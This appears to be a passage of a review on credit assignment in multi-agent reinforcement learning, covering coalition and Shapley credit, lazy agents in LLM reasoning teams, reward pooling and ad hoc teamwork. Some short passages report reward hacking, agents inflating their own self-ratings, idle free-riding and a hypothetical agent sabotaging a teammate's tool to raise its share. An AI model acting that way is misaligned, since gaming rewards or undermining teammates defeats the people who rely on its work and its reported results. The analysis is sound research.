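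CORA's computation grows much faster as agents are added. With six agents, the early version has to evaluate up to 64 combinations of actions and solve an optimisation problem for every time step in the batch. Ji and colleagues call this overhead the method's main limitation. It might still be acceptable in a slow simulator, but in a fast one MAPPO could collect much more experience in the same time. A comparison at equal running time would show whether CORA's faster learning per step makes up for the extra computation.

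The quality of the baselines is another concern. In Zhao and Xie's tests, COMA won at most 7 per cent of battles on any StarCraft task, even on maps where several other methods won nearly all of theirs. Because COMA barely learned, beating it is weak evidence that coalition credit improves on individual credit. GPAE's results suggest that a counterfactual method with better value estimates would be much harder to beat.

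Scores from different papers don't show which credit rule is better. With eight marines against nine, nucleolus Q-learning won about 80 per cent of battles and MACA won 99 per cent, but with five against six, the nucleolus method won nearly 100 per cent and MACA won 87 per cent. Li and colleagues trained nucleolus Q-learning for at most 2.5 million steps, while Zhao and Xie trained MACA for 8 million on these maps, and the underlying algorithms also differ.

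Coalition credit should matter most in large teams, where there are many possible groups and a shared advantage is noisiest. The best evidence comes from MACA, whose average lead over MAPPO on SMACv2 was at least as large with ten units a side (27 points) as with five (22 points). But MACA uses one group per agent and does not solve for a division of the team's advantage. CORA's MuJoCo teams had at most six agents, few enough to evaluate every coalition, so those results don't show how CORA performs when it has to leave most coalitions out.

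## Free-riding in teams trained on a shared reward

A team can have a high win rate even when one agent does almost nothing. If three strong agents can win without the fourth, the team reward is the same whether or not the fourth helps. People often call this free-riding, but an agent can be idle for several reasons, some unrelated to incentives.

### Idle by choice or by learning

Suppose two robots load a van, and each receives the total number of parcels loaded as its reward. They load 6 parcels if both work, 4 if only one does and none if both rest. Each robot should always work, because that raises the total by 2 or 4. Now suppose that working also subtracts 3 from a robot's own reward but not from its partner's. If its partner works, a robot gets 6 − 3 = 3 from working and 4 from resting, so it rests. This is free-riding in the strict sense, and it gives the pair a combined reward of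 5, compared with 6 if both had worked.

If the effort is instead subtracted from the team reward, that reward is 6 − 6 = 0 when both robots work and 4 − 3 = 1 when only one does. One robot should therefore rest, because the team reward is higher when it does.

Agents trained only on a team reward face no individual penalty for contributing, so they can't free-ride in the strict sense. A designer could introduce such a penalty by accident, for instance by penalising each language model for the length of its own replies. Without one, an agent is idle either because learning failed or because its idleness is best for the team.

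The term "lazy agent" comes from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017). They noticed that once one agent had learned something useful, its partner's clumsy attempts lowered the team's reward, which could discourage the partner from learning. Their remedy was value-decomposition networks, the VDN method in the StarCraft comparisons.

Accurate credit can produce the same result. Suppose a skilled robot works alongside a beginner, which can try to help or stay out of the way. An attempt adds 6 parcels if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. If the beginner succeeds 10 per cent of the time, each attempt changes the total by 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2 parcels on average. The shared advantage, counterfactual credit and the Shapley value all make the beginner less likely to try. It then gets less practice, which could have raised its success rate above 25 per cent, the point beyond which helping increases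 the total on average. The effect resembles relative overgeneralisation, except that the action looks bad because of the agent's own inexperience.

### A reasoning agent that stopped reasoning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a lazy agent in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents take turns until they have an answer. The meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and the reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents use the same model with different instructions, so they share their weights as well as their reward and can hardly have separate interests.

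ReMA trains with a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and an attempt's advantage is how much better it did than the group's average. Every turn that either agent takes in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage.

In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply, then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

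To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one message and checked how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

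The team's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent after training, a difference of three problems. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 52.0 per cent, so training didn't clearly make the team worse. But a single model trained with GRPO averaged 55.1 per cent, so the second role brought no benefit.

Instructions against blank and trivial replies raised the trained team's MATH500 accuracy to 75.6 per cent. They also narrowed the gap between the agents, although the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

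A message's influence doesn't show how useful it is, because a wrong hint can change the next message a great deal and a correct confirmation may change it very little. The blank replies and weak results, together with the influence scores, are more convincing evidence of laziness than the scores alone.

### Fewer turns

Shared credit may not have been the only cause. ReMA's training objective divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, so that long attempts don't dominate. If two attempts succeed, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one. Zhang and colleagues argue that this biases the model toward short attempts. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

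Their theorem compares two attempts with the same final reward and doesn't establish a general preference for short ones. A short failure is penalised more than a long one, not less as they say, because its penalty is divided by a smaller number. If short and long attempts at a problem succeed equally often, both have an average advantage of zero, which the division doesn't change. With only two ways to continue, the average update favours whichever succeeds more often, with or without the division.

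The division still seems to matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, removes it and adds a bonus for messages that influence the next one. To measure a message's influence, the method compares the probability of the next message with and without it, then averages the result over messages with nearly the same meaning. Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. It rewards a restart if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable.

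Dr. MAMR reached 78.4 per cent on MATH500 in the comparison of influence. On the 7-billion-parameter model it averaged 58.4 per cent over the seven benchmarks, and on a model twice that size it averaged 62.5, compared with 58.1 for a single model and 57.2 for ReMA. The following table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues took out one part at a time, using the smaller model (accuracy in per cent):

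| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| With division by turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without the influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

Restoring the division lowered all four scores, so the division probably contributed to the problem, though the theorem doesn't explain how. Removing the influence bonus lowered the scores more. However, AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its drop from 20.0 to 13.3 is a difference of two problems.

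Two details make the gains harder to interpret. To teach restarts, Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples with mistakes inserted by GPT-4o, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The influence formula also seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, it takes the next message's log-probability without the earlier message and subtracts its log-probability with that message, which would give the most influential messages the lowest scores. The code presumably uses the opposite sign, since the reasoning agent's influence rose throughout training.

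Zhang and colleagues tried to assign finer credit by adding a score for every turn from a separate model that judges reasoning steps, but training collapsed within about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. However, their formula adds the score to the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of to the advantage, so this wasn't a fair test of scoring each turn.

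### Taking one agent away

A more direct way to detect an idle agent is to remove it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, do this in a team where a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver reads it and answers. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit, before rescaling, is the team's result minus the Solver's solo result:

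| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

Li and colleagues say that this discourages free-riding, because a Thinker that makes no difference gets no credit. They also prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the Thinker's expected update unchanged. The solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so its result acts only as a baseline. CCPO then rescales the credit, but when answers are graded only as right or wrong, a message that leads to more right answers on a given problem still gets more credit on average.

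Any advantage over a shared reward would therefore need another source, and reduced noise is an unlikely one. The paper's variance argument compares CCPO with a raw reward with no baseline, but GRPO already subtracts the average of the team's attempts at the same problem. The solo result is a separate random sample, so it adds noise. If the team and the Solver alone each solve a problem three times out of four, the variance of the Thinker's raw credit on that problem doubles, from about 0.19 to 0.38.

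CCPO also changes the Solver's reward to a mix of the team's result and the solo result, with more weight on the solo result when the Thinker hasn't been helping. CCPO doesn't test the Solver's contribution by removing it, because then there would be no answer. This is a serious gap, since the lazy agent in ReMA was the one that carried out the reasoning and gave the final answer.

Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on four models, training each with GRPO. Each cell gives the accuracy with the shared reward, then with CCPO, in per cent:

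| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

CCPO did better on MATH500 and MinervaMath with every model, but the other results are mixed. On AIME25 it did worse with both models that have scores, and with a different optimiser it lowered OLMo 3 7B's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. Each result comes from a single run, and CCPO also used extra solo attempts that the shared-reward teams didn't have.

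To check that the Solver was using the Thinker's work, Li and colleagues removed the Thinker after training. MATH500 accuracy fell from 61.0 to 56.4 per cent on the smallest model, from 53.4 to 52.0 on Llama and from 77.6 to 76.0 on Qwen2.5 7B. The Thinkers were therefore contributing something, but nobody ran the same test on teams trained with a shared reward, so we don't know whether CCPO reduced their free-riding.

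The same paper also tests a second method, SEPO, in which agents rate themselves and each other, and these ratings slightly shift each agent's reward. SEPO did better than the shared reward on some benchmarks and worse on others. When the answer is right, SEPO also lets an agent raise its own reward at its partner's expense by rating itself highly.

### Shapley credit in name

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, which trains a planner that hands out subtasks to workers with access to tools. Again, one model plays every role. Each agent's reward combines the team's result, a score for valid tool use and a measure of its contribution. The paper calls this last part Shapley-based, and Zhang's survey of credit methods describes SHARP as sampling coalitions. But the formula only removes one worker at a time:

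worker's credit = team's result − result with that worker's part masked out.

SHARP's formula differs most from the Shapley value when workers' contributions overlap or depend on each other. Suppose two workers independently find the fact that the planner needs. Removing either one changes nothing, so SHARP's formula gives both zero, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1/2. A score of zero can therefore mean that a worker did nothing or that it did useful work which a teammate duplicated. If the answer needs both workers, SHARP's formula gives each 1, while the Shapley value again gives each 1/2.

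The planner's contribution score is the average of its workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant. Since the team's result is either 0 or 1, workers can have positive credits only in successful runs and negative credits only in failed ones. The planner's score is therefore zero after every failure, even if a worker it called caused that failure. After a success, a plan that needed every worker scores higher than one with a backup. The result without a worker depends on the planner's own choices, unlike a baseline, so this part of the reward can change what the planner is trained to do.

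With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6 per cent on four question-answering benchmarks, while MATPO, a similar method that gives every agent the shared result, averaged 30.8 per cent. On MuSiQue, where questions need several facts, SHARP scored 50.8 and MATPO 47.0. Giving contribution credit only to the planner produced 47.6, and only to the workers, 48.0. These gains over MATPO, 0.6 and 1.0 points, add up to 1.6, so more than half of SHARP's 3.8-point gain came from combining the two.

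SHARP also slightly reduced the share of harmful workers, those whose removal would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, from 5.5 to 4.4 per cent. The share whose removal would have turned a right answer into a wrong one rose from 11.0 to 13.0 per cent. Removing any one of the other workers, about 83 per cent of the total, would have made no difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of the calls to these workers could be redundant. Some may be useful backups, which removing one worker at a time can't reveal.

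### Replaying the conversation

Removing an agent changes what later agents read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that this can shift the agent's measured contribution by an amount that more samples don't reduce. An agent that writes filler might look useful only because its teammate handles a blank message badly. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank, but it does affect the comparisons between agents that one would use to find a lazy agent.

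An alternative, C3, replaces a message with others that the same agent might have written and lets the rest of the team finish the task. This works because a team that communicates only through recorded text can be restarted exactly from any point, which is rarely possible with physical robots. If the agents depend on something outside the record, such as a changing website, an exact restart is no longer guaranteed.

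In the training experiments, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each plan. Suppose the first plan leads to three right answers and the second to one. The first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, and the second's is −0.5. C3 compares each of the Actor's solutions only with the others that follow the same plan. Under the first plan, a right answer gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1, so the wrong solution is penalized while the good plan still gets positive credit.

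Chen and colleagues compared C3's ranking of messages with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh continuations of each message. With four continuations, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. The correlation for a critic trained on the same data was only 0.29. A learned critic can therefore estimate a message's value poorly, at least for a team like this one.

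They then trained the team with C3, with MAPPO and with MAGRPO. As they describe it, MAGRPO compares complete attempts at a problem and gives every message in an attempt the same score. Each method had eight attempts per problem and five training runs:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
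| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

On MATH500, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points, the largest lead that any of these methods has over training on a shared score. That comparison limited each generation to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the untrained team by an average of 2.3 points and MAPPO by 1.2, but each was trained only once. MAGRPO became unstable at this limit. C3 used 37 per cent fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it reuses each plan for several solutions.

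Credit is harder to estimate reliably in long chains of agents. Chen and colleagues estimated the first agent's credits twice, from separate halves of the continuations, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Noise increased somewhat, but the correlation fell mainly because the first agent's choice of message made almost no difference to the result of the ten-agent chain, which leaves that agent very little to learn from however its credit is calculated.

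C3 credits replies for their results rather than for effort itself. If every reply an agent samples is blank or copied, they all lead to about the same result and get about the same credit, so the agent must occasionally write a useful reply before C3 can reinforce writing one.

### Individuals or coalitions?

These methods mostly refine how credit is assigned to individual agents. CCPO and SHARP estimate an agent's credit by removing that agent, and Dr. MAMR scores the influence of one message at a time. Its influence score, which Zhang and colleagues call "Shapley-inspired", averages over similar messages rather than over groups of agents.

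C3 comes closer to coalition credit. The Reasoner's credit is the value of its plan when the Actor's solution is resampled, and the Actor's credit is what its solution adds once the plan is fixed. Apart from a scaling factor, these are the agents' marginal contributions in one fixed order, which is also how Kuba and colleagues break down the team's advantage. C3 therefore assigns a value to the group of agents that have acted so far, but it does not measure what the first and third agents achieved together regardless of the second.

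*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) sorts 84 works by what receives the credit or training signal. The signal goes to agents in 23 works, roles in 10, the coordinating agent in 8, turns in 5 and messages in 2. The other 36 have no such label, and there is no category for subgroups.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that values every coalition of agents. To find out what a coalition would have achieved, the method replays the conversation up to the first turn of an agent outside it. The coalition's agents then write new messages, while the absent agents do nothing or use a fixed reference model. The full Shapley formula converts the results into credits, so an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets no credit.

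Yang and colleagues report no experiments. They use Shapley credit only when the team succeeds. After a failure, they look for the first mistake and reward attempts to repair it. Their method therefore wouldn't assign values to coalitions in the case that motivated CORA, where a subgroup acted well but the joint action failed.

### Can core credit excuse a passive agent?

Core credit might itself encourage free-riding. CORA penalises uneven credits, so after a success it may give an idle agent part of the credit its teammate earned.

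To test this, suppose robot A can work or rest and robot B can help or idle. They load 18 parcels if both are active, 16 if only A is, 8 if only B is and none if neither is. Helping always raises the total. If both choose by coin toss, the average is 10.5. Now suppose A works and B idles, so the team's advantage is 16 − 10.5 = +5.5. A's own coalitional advantage is +6.5 and B's is −2.5. The table gives B's credit for that round and its average credit for each action:

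| Rule | B idles while A works | B's average for helping | B's average for idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | +5.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Counterfactual credit | −1 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Shapley value | −1.75 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| CORA, small penalty on uneven credits | −1 | +2.125 | −2.125 |
| CORA, penalty weight of 1 | +2.5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |

With the latest version's small penalty, the total to divide is 5.5 and A must get at least 6.5, so B gets at most −1. Likewise, in a team of any size with zero slack, an agent's teammates together get at least their own coalitional advantage, so the agent can't get more than its counterfactual credit. An agent therefore can't be rewarded if it did worse than usual given what its teammates did.

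With the early version's weight of 1, the preference for even credit outweighs that limit, and B gets +2.5 for doing nothing. B also gets credit for doing nothing if the sample omits the coalition containing only A. Nothing then stops the credit from being split evenly, so each robot gets +2.75.

Even so, B's average credit favours helping under every rule. The shared advantage gives an idle robot more credit in this round than either version of CORA does, but it gives less when both robots do nothing. CORA weakens the average push towards helping by 15 per cent with the small penalty and by half with a weight of 1. For two agents with two actions each, an exact critic and a small penalty, CORA always keeps more than half of the push towards an action that never hurts the team.

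That bound doesn't cover larger teams. When the core is empty, an agent's allocation can exceed its counterfactual credit by up to the slack. In the three-agent example with a joint advantage of −2, agent 2's counterfactual credit was −2, but the least core gave it +4/3 because it belonged to a promising pair. If agent 2 had been idling, this positive credit would have reinforced the idling. The least core distinguishes passive agents from active ones only through the coalition values, and in some tasks an agent contributes most by staying out of the way.

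## Agents with separate interests or unfamiliar partners

When agents learn from a single team reward, none of them gains by undermining the others. But agents that work for different owners may each have their own reward. Joint value is then the expected sum of these rewards, and an agent has no reason to raise it unless someone changes the signal it learns from.

One way to change an agent's objective is to pool the rewards of a subgroup, so that each member learns from the subgroup's combined reward. This resembles coalition credit, but coalition credit divides an advantage computed from the total reward of all agents. Pooling gives each member a new objective, which changes its average update.

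### When contributing pays

Suppose six agents share an irrigation channel. Clearing it costs an agent 5 and brings each of the six agents 2, including the one that did the work. Each clearing therefore adds 12 − 5 = 7 to the joint value, whatever the others do. Whether an agent gains by clearing depends on whose rewards it learns from:

| Agents whose rewards count | Change when one of them clears the channel | Does clearing pay? |
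|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 2 − 5 = −3 | No |
| A pair | 4 − 5 = −1 | No |
| A team of three | 6 − 5 = +1 | Yes |
| All six | 12 − 5 = +7 | Yes |

In general, contributing raises a pool's total reward when the number of agents in the pool times the benefit to each exceeds the cost. With two teams of three, all six agents would clear the channel and earn 7 each, although none of them learns from the joint value. If clearing cost 7, a team of three would lose 1 for each member who cleared, and only a pool of four or more agents would gain.

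On incentives alone, then, no subgroup reward can beat a whole-group reward at raising joint value. Learning agents sometimes do better with subgroups anyway.

### Pickers and cleaners

In the grid game Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow only while agents keep a nearby river clean, and cleaning earns nothing. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in four setups: individual rewards, three teams of two, two teams of three, and one team of six. Team members learned from their team's average reward, and each setup ran eight times.

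Both kinds of small team earned more than the single group, and agents with individual rewards earned least. In a typical run with individual rewards, five agents picked apples while one cleaned. The single group usually had four cleaners and two pickers. The small teams tended towards two cleaners and four pickers, the most productive split.

A second paper went further. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, let agents learn from a weighted mix of their own reward, their team's average and the whole group's average. With three teams of two, these mixes gave the following average rewards per agent:

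| Weight on own reward | Weight on team | Weight on whole group | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |

The agents in the first row had joint value as their objective, yet they produced less of it than agents with partly selfish objectives. Their incentives were already right, so the problem was learning. Under a whole-group reward, every agent gets 1/6 for each apple, including the one that picks it. With the mix in the last row, the picker gets 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 and everyone else gets 0.13, so an agent can tell much more easily that picking apples increases its reward.

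The selfish component therefore works partly as a crude form of credit assignment. These experiments varied the reward and kept the learning method fixed, so they don't show whether better credit assignment would have had the same effect. Agents trained on a whole-group reward with counterfactual or coalition credit might reach the productive split without a selfish component.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* why sharing reward within a moderately sized team can work best. In a larger team, a cleaner is more likely to have a teammate picking an apple at that moment, so it more often gets a share of reward immediately for cleaning. But as the team grows, its average reward approaches a constant, and in the limit it carries no information about what any one agent did.

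For teams of ordinary size, the problem is less severe than the limit implies. If the agents' rewards vary independently, averaging over n agents shrinks one agent's effect to 1/n of its size but the noise only to 1/√n. The agent can still detect its own effect, but it needs about n times as much experience to do so.

The tests fit this account fairly well. In a small game where visiting one state makes a reward available in another, a single agent earned 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward, and a pair earned 66.5 per cent of the best possible for two. When Cleanup had only one team, it did best with two or four agents. In a team of six, two of the three cleaners worked on the same stretch of river. However, larger teams also meant more agents in the game, so part of the decline may come from more agents sharing one orchard.

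### Who receives the bonus

Designers often speed up learning by adding bonuses for useful intermediate steps. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, show that who receives these bonuses can matter a lot. In one Overcooked kitchen, a counter separates two cooks, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. They split 20 points for each proper soup they deliver, and there are also bonuses, such as 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot.

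When the cooks shared the bonuses, their average return was 65.6. When each bonus went only to the cook that acted, the return was 0.4, although the bonuses and their team total were the same. In 150 test episodes, cooks trained with individual bonuses delivered 407 soups, all worthless. Most contained a single onion, because picking up any cooked soup earned a bonus of 5.

Urgun and Gungor also started from a better set of bonuses, which gave the supplier 1.5 of the 6 points for each ingredient the cook put in the pot. Giving all 6 to the cook reduced useful placements from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. They conclude that the supplier stops supplying when it gets no share. But it would still have received 10 points for every proper soup, so supplying would have earned it more points in the end. It probably never learned this, since agents with no bonuses at all delivered nothing. The change therefore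 interfered with learning as well as incentives.

To find the better bonuses, Urgun and Gungor had a language model rewrite the reward program using measurements of which actions and agents the program favoured. The resulting program scored 87.2, compared with 37.3 without the measurements. A simpler method, which gave the model only training records, scored 65.1. With twice as much training, the simpler method scored nearly as well (163.1 against 168.0). The experiments had only two agents, and the allocation matters only if each agent learns from a separate reward, because moving a bonus from one agent to the other doesn't change the team's total.

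### Gains at outsiders' expense

Pooling can also create an incentive to do harm. Suppose an agent at the irrigation channel can divert water to its own team of three at a loss of 1 to itself. Each of its two teammates gains 2, and each of the three outsiders loses 2. The agent wouldn't divert the water under an individual reward, which would change by −1, or under a whole-group reward, which would change by −1 + 4 − 6 = −3. It would divert the water under a team reward, which would change by −1 + 4 = +3. If all six agents do this, each loses 1 from its own diversion, gains 4 from its teammates' and loses 6 from the other team's, so everyone ends up 3 worse off.

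Coalition credit under a team reward doesn't create this incentive. If all three members of one team divert water, their pooled reward rises by 9, but coalitional advantages depend on the total for all six agents, which falls by 9.

Learning agents have shown a milder version of the problem. In another experiment by Radke and colleagues, 30 agents met in random pairs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating cost an agent 1 and gave its partner a benefit b. The agents could see a partner's team but not its identity. With five teams of six and b = 2, they learned to cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else. With b = 5, they cooperated with outsiders too.

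Radke and colleagues calculate that cooperation pays if the chance of meeting a teammate is at least 2c/(b + c), where c is the cost. For b = 5 this is 1/3, and the actual chance was 1/5, so they describe the cooperation as going against the agents' incentives. The formula splits the gain from helping a teammate between two agents but charges the whole cost of helping an outsider to one. In the experiment, the whole team shared both. If ν is the chance of meeting a teammate, the condition is then

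ν(b − c) ≥ (1 − ν)c, or ν ≥ c/b,

which is exactly 1/5.

But both formulas are for an agent that has to treat all partners alike. These agents could tell teammates from outsiders, and helping an outsider always lowered their team's reward. It isn't clear why they did it at b = 5. In the credo paper, Radke and colleagues suggest that strong positive feedback from games with teammates, together with less variable rewards, favoured cooperation in general. The loss from helping an outsider was also only 1/6 of a point per team member, which is hard to detect in an average that depends on five other agents. If this explanation is right, the agents helped outsiders because they learned imprecisely, and better credit assignment could make them help less.

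In Cleanup, too, one team could benefit from the others' work. When agents were split into three teams of two, two of the teams typically provided one cleaner each, while both members of the third picked apples. Rewards were still fairly equal, and everyone did better than under individual rewards. The agents could also fire a punishing beam at each other but rarely did. There is evidence that teams withhold help from outsiders, but agents in these games had little to gain by attacking them.

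### Negotiated payments

Agents can also keep their separate rewards and transfer some of that reward to each other. When one agent diverts water, its team gains 3 and the outsiders lose 6, so the outsiders could give the team between 3 and 6 to prevent the diversion, and both sides would be better off. This works only if the outsiders can take part in the bargaining. It also gives agents an incentive to threaten to divert water.

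In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents negotiate such payments without further training. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others, and asks for or offers compensation. Afterwards, the agents estimate their contributions and settle the payments. In the Escape Room game, one agent must pay 1 to pull a lever so that the other can open a door and win 10. If the agent who opens the door pays the other 5.5, each ends up with 4.5, its Shapley value. They still have to agree on who pulls the lever, because each agent gets 4.5 in either role.

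Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed this game without negotiation. Ordinary negotiation sometimes worked, and the full method, Shapley-Coop, produced both cooperation and a roughly equal division. In a battle game for four heroes, attacking earned an agent 2 points, while healing or drawing the enemy's fire earned 0.5. Agents that used ordinary negotiation mostly attacked, whereas those using Shapley-Coop shared the job of drawing fire and did better as a team.

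The division of rewards was less convincing in a simulated software company. On one task, the programmer and the chief technology officer each received 25 per cent of the reward, although a project-management measure put the programmer's share of the work at 31 to 47 per cent and the chief technology officer's at 5 to 12 per cent. The printed formula for dividing rewards may not help, because it counts only what each agent adds to the full team. In the Escape Room each agent adds 9, so their combined credit would be twice the total available.

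Agents that own their payoffs can leave a group, so the core's idea of stability applies to them literally. *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (Hamed and Shamma, 2023) presents a bargaining process in which agents settle on a division in the core if one exists and never settle otherwise.

Rewarding agents with their Shapley shares can also encourage sabotage. Suppose either of two agents can find the same fact, which is worth 1 to the team, so each gets 1/2. If one permanently breaks the other's search tool, the team still succeeds and the saboteur's share rises to 1. Yang and colleagues argue that Shapley shares discourage sabotage because hurting a teammate lowers the total and so doesn't raise one's own share, but in this example the total stays at 1. The evaluation would detect the sabotage only if it tested the other agent with a working tool.

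### Playing with strangers

Agents with identical interests can still fail when they meet, because they may have learned different conventions. In a corridor version of the matching game, two robots earn 10 if both keep left or both keep right. If a robot from a pair that learned to keep left meets one from a pair that learned to keep right, they earn nothing.

A robot that starts at random and then copies its partner's last choice would do much better. Over ten meetings with a partner that never changes sides, it would average 95 out of 100. But two such robots that start on different sides would swap sides every time and score zero. Adapting to a partner with fixed habits is therefore easier than adapting to one that is also adapting.

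Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with partners that an agent hasn't trained with. In the version that Wang and colleagues study in their axiomatic framework, each episode uses a new team drawn from a pool of agents that the algorithm controls and a pool of agents that it doesn't. Training maximises the average team reward over these mixed teams. Five existing methods, including MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, had trained the uncontrolled agents in fixed teams.

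Their Shapley Machine adds constraints to an existing learning algorithm. Each agent i has its own value estimate, Vᵢ, and the estimates should add up to the team's value. To encourage this, agent i learns from

R − Σ [ Vⱼ(now) − γVⱼ(next) ],

where R is the team reward, γ is the discount on future rewards and the sum runs over the other agents. This is the part of the reward that the others' estimates don't already account for. (In practice the algorithm subtracts only a fraction of the sum, because early estimates are poor.) The Banzhaf Machine drops this requirement, so every agent learns from the full team reward. In both, the agents share one network, and the learning target averages forecasts based on one step of real rewards, two steps and so on. The number of forecasts equals the number of coalitions, which is 31 for five agents, unless the episode is shorter than that.

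Despite their names, neither machine estimates what a subgroup contributes, because the derivation assigns every coalition the whole team's value. The number of coalitions only sets how far ahead the forecasts extend, and even that may matter little, since 31 and 70 forecasts gave nearly identical results in one test. Wang and colleagues prove that the learned values are Shapley values if they meet the conditions of efficiency, symmetry and linearity. But equal shares of the team's value would also meet these conditions as the algorithm applies them, because nothing forces the value of a useless agent to zero. The results therefore provide evidence about learning with changing teammates, but little about coalition credit.

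Wang and colleagues tested the machines on a predator-prey game and several StarCraft battles. They built each machine on two existing algorithms: IPPO, an independent form of PPO, and POAM, which also learns to predict its teammates' behaviour. These are the results of the POAM versions with two kinds of unfamiliar partner:

- Some partners came from familiar training methods but from new runs, so they might have different conventions. The Shapley Machine did best in every scenario except the largest battle, with ten units against eleven.
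- Others came from methods that were absent from training. The agents trained with partners from MAPPO, QMIX and IQL, then met partners from IPPO and VDN. Here the Banzhaf Machine did as well as the Shapley Machine or better in most scenarios.

Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing the values to add up may make agents less able to handle new types of partner. The evidence is weak, because each result averages only five training runs and the uncertainty ranges are wide. In the two largest battles, the Banzhaf Machine was also the same as plain POAM, because the episodes were too short for the prescribed number of forecasts. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that current methods don't yet generalise well to new teammates.

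### Skill and willingness

A good score with strangers shows that an agent can coordinate beyond the team it trained in, but it doesn't show that the agent would help if helping reduced its own reward, because every agent in these tests gained from the same team reward. The partners had also learned to win the same battles, and none had a reason to exploit a cooperative teammate. Their policies no longer changed, like that of the robot that always keeps to one side.

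A bad team score is just as hard to interpret on its own. An agent that does poorly with strangers may lack the skill to coordinate with them, or it may never have learned to give weight to their reward. The robots in the corridor were both trying to get past, but failed because they had different habits.

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments come closer to testing willingness to cooperate, because agents had to give up some of their own reward to help. Agents trained with a cooperation benefit of 5 helped both outsiders and teammates, while those trained with a benefit of 2 helped only teammates. Because Radke and colleagues trained a separate population for each benefit, this shows how payoffs affect what agents learn, but not what an agent trained with one benefit would do when faced with another. A more direct test would freeze the trained agents and then vary how much reward they give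 up by helping, whether outsiders share the reward, and whether the partner helps in return. Even then, the results would apply only to situations like those in the test.
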